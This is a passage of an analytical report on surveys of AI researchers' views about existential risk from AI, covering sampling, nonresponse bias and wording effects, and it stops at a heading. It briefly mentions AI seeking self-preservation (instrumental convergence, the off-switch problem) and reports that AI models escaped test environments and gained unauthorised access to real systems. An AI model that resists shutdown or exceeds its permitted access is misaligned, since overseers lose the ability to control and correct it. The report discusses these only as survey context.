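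This result is mixed for the advocates because most researchers agree that the problem matters, but many may still assume that people who worry about AI don't understand it. The answers also cannot show whether Russell's reputation made his argument more persuasive, because everyone who got these questions read the same summary. Some respondents may have been reading the argument for the first time.

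### Before and after the endorsements of 2023

The pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were about fourteen months apart. If those endorsements changed many researchers' minds, the 2023 respondents should have been more worried than the 2022 respondents.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
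| Even chance of HLMI by | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want more safety research | 68% | 70% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Average chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Average chance that loss of control over AI causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The 2023 respondents were no more worried than the 2022 respondents on any measure of danger, apart from one rise of half a percentage point that could easily be chance. They were clearly less worried about extremely bad outcomes, and the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell by ten points. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, random sampling alone would very rarely produce a drop that large. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so the share would fall a lot even if some of them only moved from 10% to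 5%. The average chance given to extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so the 2023 respondents gave less weight to extreme outcomes in general.

The two questions about extinction or disempowerment are closer to AI risk concerns as defined here, and the answers to both barely changed. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, so its true average could have risen by about four points or fallen by about three. The surveys could have missed a small effect of the endorsements, but they would probably have detected a large one.

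Support for more safety research grew by 19 points in the six years before the endorsements, or about three points a year. It then grew slightly more slowly, by two points in fourteen months. Most of the growth came before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, though Russell and others were already arguing for such research. Grace and colleagues defined safety research so broadly that a respondent could support it without fearing extinction. Their examples include work on making algorithms easier to interpret and on policies to maximise AI's public benefits. In 2023 they added work against bias to the examples for some respondents, and the answers hardly changed. Respondents were also rating how much priority the research should get compared with what it already had, so support could stay at 70% even if they wanted more and more of it.

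The timing of these changes complicates the rival explanation that progress in AI made researchers worry. Support for safety research rose sharply between 2016 and 2022, although the HLMI forecast moved by only a year. The forecast then moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, but estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not rise. The surveys thus provide no evidence that researchers became more afraid because they expected HLMI sooner. Opinions about what would follow HLMI were also steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty.

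This comparison has serious gaps as a test of influence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two rounds, and the surveys had no control group of researchers who had used the chatbots but missed the endorsements. The endorsements might have raised concern while something else lowered it, such as familiarity with chatbots that were often useful and sometimes silly. The respondents were also different people. The 2023 invitations went to authors from six venues instead of two, though the NeurIPS and ICML authors gave answers very similar to everyone else's where Grace and colleagues checked.

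Finally, researchers could have come to find the warnings more credible without changing their own estimates. Someone who said 5% in both years may have stopped dismissing colleagues who said 30%, and none of the measures in the table would show that change.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Smartmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also gives a median of 10% and an average of 18%, based on 1,489 answers.

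The median can double even if few people change their minds. If most respondents choose round numbers, the median stays near 5% when slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, and moves to 10% when slightly more than half do. In 2023, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% across all three versions of the question.

The rise is still what one would expect if the endorsements had slowly persuaded people. But AI had kept improving, and the HLMI forecast moved five years closer. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a change in who answered could explain part of the rise.

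AI Impacts also excluded 23% of the responses to its 2024 survey, analysing 1,580 of 2,052, because it had invited those respondents by mistake. In an October 2025 defence of its methods, it had criticised a rival survey partly for apparently excluding about 20% of its completed responses. AI Impacts had a good reason for its own exclusions, but they make the 2024 results harder to compare with those from 2023.

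The 2024 organisers think their sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues the survey recruits from. These researchers know the most capable systems best but have a financial interest in them, so underrepresenting them could bias the results in either direction.

Despite the higher median, 34% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, the same share as for faster progress, though support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents also worried more about other harms than about losing control of AI. Some 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The 72% who wanted more safety research therefore probably include many who were thinking mainly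 of false information.

### The people who did not answer

The 2023 results led to headlines in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased towards alarmist views. Nonresponse bias could have this effect in a sample of any size if worried researchers were more likely to answer.

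The worst case is easy to work out. In 2023, 15% of those who received the invitation answered, and 58% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Let *q* be the share of the other 85% who would have done the same. The share among everyone invited is then

$$0.15\times0.58+0.85\times q$$

| Share of non-respondents who would give at least 5% | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
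| 0% | 9% |
| 29% (half the respondents' share) | 33% |
| 49% | 50% |
| 58% (the same as respondents) | 58% |
| 100% | 94% |

Without evidence about the people who did not answer, the true share of researchers who see at least a 5% chance of disaster could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. The claim that *most* do is fragile, because it fails if the share is about ten points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. It is much safer to say that many do, because even if non-respondents were only half as likely to give such an answer, a third of everyone invited would still do so. For 2024, when about 10% answered and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the possible range is even wider, from about 5% to 95%.

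Grace has several kinds of evidence that the bias is small, some of it from people who opened the survey. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, about 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace also considered a pessimistic case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the 5% who then skipped the later question on extinction were the least worried of those who remained. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. It is therefore very unlikely that sceptics distorted the results by leaving when they reached the questions on extinction.

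Safety researchers may have been especially eager to take part, and a few wrote to make sure that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents did too. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn anybody.

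Respondents might have guessed the purpose of the survey from the organisers' names. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. All the combinations of logos drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She admits this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more replies.

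The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, were only about two-thirds as likely to answer as the average invitee, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so the effect on the totals is small. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia also answered less often. They expected HLMI sooner and saw more risk, so representing them fully might have made the sample slightly more worried.

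This is fairly good evidence that alarmed researchers did not flood the survey. It is weaker evidence that the survey reached researchers who think forecasting the future of AI is a waste of time. A vague invitation hides the word "extinction", but people who object to any such forecasting can decline without opening the survey. They would be missing from every group in the sample, including the group that had thought little about the subject. For the 2024 round, Grace added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Only twelve people used it, two of whom hoped to prevent consequences they expected from such research. These responses show that some people refuse on principle, but there are far too few to estimate how many do.

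Grace suggests that a future survey could pay some people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. If half of a randomly chosen group answered in return for a large payment, and 58% of them again gave at least 5%, the worst-case range for that group would narrow to between 29% and 79%. Because the extra respondents would have needed a lot of persuading, they would also probably better represent those who still refused.

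Even if everyone answered, the results would still depend on who chooses to become an AI researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to achieve little have less reason to make a career of it. This would tend to make the forecast dates too early, but its effect on estimates of danger is less clear.

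### Money and independence

Critics also suspect that the organisers want results that will please their funders. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to distort anything to get it. Much of the money goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to get biased results.

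This is a reasonable answer to an accusation of cheating, but people who share their funders' outlook may choose questions that reflect it without being dishonest. The AI Impacts surveys are also partly connected to the campaigns they help to evaluate. In their 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues thank Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who were both behind the 2015 open letter, for help with the research. The list of participants who agreed to be named includes Bengio, though one answer among 2,778 makes no practical difference.

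The better defence is that outsiders can check the work. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues registered their questions and planned analysis in advance, and a journal published both the 2016 and 2023 results. They also reported the answers that make their survey look unreliable, and those answers are a more serious problem than the funding.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023, forecasts of HLMI depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The two wordings should give the same forecast, because both ask about the same expectations. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their dates might have been considerably later if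 they had asked for probabilities instead.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two events should come at nearly the same time. In 2023 the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and in 2024 they were 2042 and 2098. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the questions. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and were not told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, a journalist can honestly report either that researchers expect machines to surpass people within twenty years or that they expect it around the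 end of the century.

The questions about danger are less sensitive to wording, but two of the results seem inconsistent. In 2023, researchers on average put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment at 16.2%, and the chance that this would happen because people *could not control* advanced AI at 19.4%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second figure should be lower. Different people answered the two questions, but random assignment makes it unlikely that chance explains the gap, and the 2022 answers show the same pattern. The second figure may be higher because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

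The effect is about three percentage points, more than the rise in the average between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control, so a reader who sees "10%" in a headline needs to know which question the researchers were asked.

### Whether a guess of 5% means anything

Some critics doubt that respondents mean the numbers they give. People who are not used to very small probabilities may write 5% when they think the danger is remote. An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, supports this. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. A reduction that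 large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

Grace answers that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something tiny. As far as she knows, nobody has replicated Karger's result. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. If reflection made the risk seem remote, their figures should be much lower. This last point is her weakest, because people who find the risk worrying are more likely to keep thinking about it.

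AI researchers are better with numbers than the average graduate, but in the 2023 survey, 196 respondents (about 7% of the sample) gave impossible answers. They assigned a lower probability to something having happened by a later date than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues removed these answers.

Forecasts of AI milestones and their dates can eventually be checked against events, unlike estimates of the risk of extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress. He found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they did better than the general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. This is a reason to suspect that dates in surveys of this kind are too late. His findings don't show whether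 the estimates of danger are too high or too low, since faster progress could bring better safeguards as well as more capable machines.

Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and should be treated as rough estimates. She also concedes that the phrase about extinction or "severe disempowerment" is broad, and that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind. But she argues that the answers are still useful because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. To refute that claim, the figures only need to describe what researchers believe, and even a worst-case share of 9% would be enough. She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, since a decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on guesses about the future.

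Sceptics also have a different argument, based on the spread of answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that in the December 2024 figures a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, and concludes that these experts "can't agree on anything". Grace and colleagues saw a similar spread in 2023 and concluded only that no evidence convinces all experts that catastrophe is certain or that it is implausible. One of Hanania's readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is far too high. That may be right, but many in the lowest quarter could believe the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, and at those odds the case for expensive precautions would be much weaker.

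## Whether knowing the arguments changes researchers' views

One possible reason AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary so widely is that many of them have never studied the arguments behind AI risk concerns. If that is right, a clear explanation of those arguments should do more to persuade them to take the concerns seriously than another famous person's signature on a public statement.

### What researchers have heard of

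For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts to measure how much they know about these arguments. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field was a fellow of ERA:AI, a Cambridge AI safety programme that also funded the survey. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 answers. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from his fellowship.

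He asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety:

- the alignment problem;
- scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people;
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of machines with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on (the fifth step of Russell's argument);
- coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

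| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

According to Field's abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

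The figures also measure familiarity with terms more than understanding of the ideas. About 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook term for choosing the model with the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them probably do this regularly. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although only 37% said they knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

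Field then analyzed respondents' answers to nine statements about AI and found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop its own drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned. LeCun and Russell had disagreed in much the same way when they argued about the coffee robot.

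Many respondents do not fit into either cluster. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger survey by Bao and colleagues, which also suggests that two clusters are too few. The largest group of the 2,352 AI scientists in that survey (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

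### Whether knowledge or concern comes first

Respondents who knew the safety terms were more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the differences in agreement.

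Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Learning about instrumental convergence may well lead a researcher to start worrying, but researchers who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. Anyone who takes a job in AI safety will also soon learn the term.

The safety researchers in the sample explain part of the link. Field's percentages for each type of career fit 86 answers rather than 111, which would mean there were about eight safety researchers. Their average answer to the question about turning off AI was so close to "strongly disagree" that none of them can have agreed. About 26 of the 111 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them (15%) agreed. If all eight safety researchers were among the 26, four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. The gap between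 22% and 41% is smaller than Field's, and with only 18 people in one group, it could easily be due to chance.

A sceptic could also use Field's reasoning against him and argue that ignorance of machine learning may cause concern, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about it than the others did. Many of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 held a similar view, blaming people's concerns largely on misunderstanding.

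Two of the most prominent cases also count against the idea that knowing the arguments is enough to change a researcher's views. Bengio understood Russell's argument in 2019 and carried on as before, and LeCun has heard it from Russell himself and still rejects it.

### An hour of argument

A better test is to ask people what they think before and after presenting the arguments to them. AI does not improve noticeably in an hour, so progress in the technology cannot explain a change of mind in that time, though it can explain one between two rounds of a survey.

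Vael Gates ran a study close to this design in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. In 97 conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented AI researchers with arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous and asked them to respond. Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* lists the main topics as the alignment problem, the incentives that could lead a machine to seek power or avoid being switched off, and the researchers' own interest in working on alignment.

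Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. That figure is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially those who seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share of all the researchers would be 25%. The question was also broad, and some may have said yes to be polite to an interviewer who had just spent an hour explaining the subject.

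Still, a quarter would be a substantial effect for one conversation with someone who was not famous. Researchers who thought the arguments valid usually also expected AGI to exist one day, but those who expected AGI did not accept the arguments as reliably. This fits Russell's argument, which starts by assuming that researchers will probably succeed.

In the notes to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warns effective altruists against treating researchers as young, easily influenced people. Gates thinks that established researchers have more settled views of the world and that changing their minds takes a longer dialogue suited to the individual.

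*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports participants' answers from before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, though few participants were researchers. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

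About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards they also said how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments.

| How much they had already heard | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
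|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but these are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, so a few people changing their answers could be enough to move the median from one to the other. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

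Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that they had already heard the arguments. In any case, only two of the ten changed their views. The pattern among the other 79 is clearer and suggests that the arguments have most of their effect the first time people hear them. If AI researchers react in the same way, explaining the arguments would persuade some newcomers, but repeating them would have little further effect. By 2025, two-thirds of Field's respondents already knew at least a little about the alignment problem.

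However, this was a very unusual audience. Before the event, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than most. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the average change would look larger than it was.

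Self-selection could also explain why prior knowledge and concern were unrelated before the event, in contrast to Field's results. People who have heard little about AI risk and aren't worried would probably stay at home, so those who did attend despite knowing little would mainly be worried. Attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody knows whether the changes lasted a week.

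### Forecasters who argue and wait

Longer exposure to other people's reasoning doesn't necessarily bring agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero. If debate had persuaded most of them, their answers should have been much closer together. But the spread doesn't show how much any one person's estimate changed.

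The Forecasting Research Institute also follows a panel of experts and superforecasters over time. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 of them gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers nine months later. They rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

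This is evidence about the effect of nine months of news, since the panel is a survey and not a debate. It also concerns how much people expect AI to matter, and someone can expect enormous effects without expecting a disaster. One point is a large step on this scale, so a forecaster could move by no more than that and still have changed their mind a good deal. On average, the superforecasters moved up by 0.39 points and the experts by 0.20, which narrowed the gap between them because the superforecasters had started lower.

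### The same argument under another name

The studies so far concern arguments, while the question of credibility is also about the people who make them. Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on both. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts and then asked them about the same statements again:

- Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*;
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
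- *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future;
- a *WIRED* article about the misuse of AI that mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

Respondents rated Russell's text as the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found that no text had a significant effect. He thinks people may be defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs. The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. On a five-point scale, the groups' final answers could easily have differed by half a point by chance.

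The result for Russell also can't show that his reputation helped. His text differs from the others in argument and style as well as author, and respondents may have thought it was better. Field repeats an observation from Gates's interviews that machine learning researchers prefer material by other machine learning researchers. But such material also tends to be more technical and less philosophical, so the preference may not be due to who wrote it.

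None of these studies presents AI researchers with the same argument attributed to different people. Grace and colleagues already show some respondents a summary of Russell's argument. They could attribute it to Russell for one group, to Hinton for another and to nobody for a third, if Hinton agreed to put his name to it. If answers varied as much as they did in Field's survey, about 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference, and the AI Impacts surveys could easily reach that many.

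### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A famous researcher's support could also work indirectly, by changing what other researchers think their colleagues believe. In the earlier example of a department, the worried researchers kept quiet because they underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. A survey can measure whether real researchers make this mistake.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced systems like ChatGPT. Respondents gave their own opinions and predicted how the others would answer. Comparing the predictions with the actual answers reveals what the survey's organisers call "false sociological beliefs".

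Suppose 30% of a department's researchers are worried about AI risk, but members of the department guess, on average, that only 10% are. A joint statement signed by the worried researchers would correct that mistake, and people who had kept quiet might speak up. If the average guess were already 30%, the department would learn nothing new about its own views from the statement. If the guess were 50%, publishing the true figure would make the worried researchers feel more isolated.

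The language researchers did misjudge each other's views, badly on some questions. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) could solve real-world problems. They also underestimated support for interdisciplinary science and for giving linguistic structure a place in their models. So a fashionable view can seem more popular than it is, even to experts. Researchers could misjudge their colleagues' concern about AI risk in either direction. A worried researcher might have thought in 2022 that nobody else was worried, and a sceptic might have thought after the statements of 2023 that everybody else was.

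On the question closest to AI risk concerns, 36% of 327 respondents found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war. They answered months before ChatGPT was released and about a year before Hinton left Google, so neither ChatGPT nor Hinton's later endorsement of these concerns can have produced the result. The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* described this as 36% of researchers who "fear" such a catastrophe, but people can find an event plausible without fearing it. A catastrophe of that size also doesn't have to involve extinction or a permanent loss of control.

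### A risk of 5% that few people name first

AI researchers may take the risk of extinction seriously even if it isn't what worries them most. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk. Yet the median respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment in 2023 and a 10% chance in 2024.

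The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things. Imagine 100 researchers who all give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of spreading false information on a large scale. If each names the harm they think is most likely, nobody will name extinction, even though their median estimate of its probability is 5%. The 2024 AI Impacts survey found a similar combination in a single group of researchers, who worried more about false information than about losing control of AI.

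*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar gap between how severe experts think a risk is and how much it concerns them. It asked them to choose their top three concerns for the next five years from 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th for severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks they specialised in but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

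Still, the combination is awkward for the advocates. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, which is hard to rank below misinformation. A researcher who ranks it there may not really mean 5%, may think the danger is too distant to worry about yet, or may accept the number without having absorbed it, as Bengio once did with Russell's argument. The 3% result is also awkward for the advocates, because it shows that even if researchers find the concerns credible, most don't consider them pressing.

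The other 97% don't necessarily dismiss the risk either. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to a focus on speculative, long-term dangers, but the figure depends on how they sorted the 3,718 answers they received, giving each up to three labels. Karanam, who did most of the labelling, lists all the labels in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and acknowledges that 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

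| Label | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

(The table leaves out about 40 other labels.)

The last five labels could all cover AI risk concerns as defined here. If no answer received more than one of them, they add up to 12%, more than malicious use. The true share is probably well below that upper limit, because an answer about "alignment" may concern a system that makes poor decisions today. But a team that grouped its labels differently could have reported that loss of control was among the most common worries. More researchers worried about the public misunderstanding AI than about existential risk under its own label.

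O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. That is a fair criticism of a headline median, but their own survey also loses a good deal of detail by asking for one worry. It is no less exposed to nonresponse bias than the AI Impacts surveys. They emailed 99,516 people and give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 answers they analysed represent about 4% of the people they emailed.

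Respondents could expect very powerful AI without being very worried about the risks. Some 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% in the same survey agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and that four in ten did not want companies to develop AI as fast as possible.

### A small poll in October 2026

The technology news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers similar questions between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, 20.4% thought misalignment was the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse, and 28.2% chose wider effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption.

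The Cybernews respondents apparently chose from a few broad categories, while O'Donovan's wrote whatever came to mind, so the difference between that 20.4% and O'Donovan's 3% doesn't show that concern grew sixfold in two years. The four surveys below asked questions too different to reveal a trend.

| Survey | What researchers had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Say whether an AI-caused catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
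| O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | Write down the one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Estimate the chance of extinction or disempowerment | Median of 10% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Name the biggest risk of the next ten years | 20.4% chose misalignment |

The poll shows no sign of a surge in concern where its questions resemble an earlier one. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment, a narrower category that should have attracted fewer people. Of the Cybernews respondents, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

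The poll's timing could have pushed the answers towards alarm. Alliancy notes that it took place during a public argument about AI safety, which a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had intensified. The respondents also included people who work on alignment, and the sample was so small that a few more or fewer of them would noticeably change the results.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes the poll as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, because more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Slowing it was favored by 39.2% and a temporary halt by 15.7%, or about 55% together. Even if the 103 respondents had been a perfectly random sample of AI researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%.

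## Warnings from AI company researchers in 2026

Cybernews polled its 103 researchers during a public argument that AI company employees had done much to start. Earlier advocates had mostly been academics, or people like Hinton who spoke freely only after leaving a company. In 2026, many of the warnings came from people who were still building the most capable systems. The warning that reached the largest audience came from a 27-year-old who was little known outside the industry.

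### "Pacing the Frontier"

In a joint statement published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They were worried about AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. They wanted a way to slow every company at once, since none could easily slow down alone. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

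*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list from that day, included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of all the signatories, 267 signed anonymously. Those who signed included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who led safety work at Google and had worked with Russell on the off-switch problem. Company leaders could sign because, as with the extinction statement of 2023, the text required nothing of their companies. The next day, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

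Nobody published how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign it. Nearly half of the signatures came from Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because of this debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. The list is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's staff than about the industry.

PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of test environments that summer and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents also alarmed people, so it is hard to attribute what followed to the speakers alone.

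### Coxon resigns

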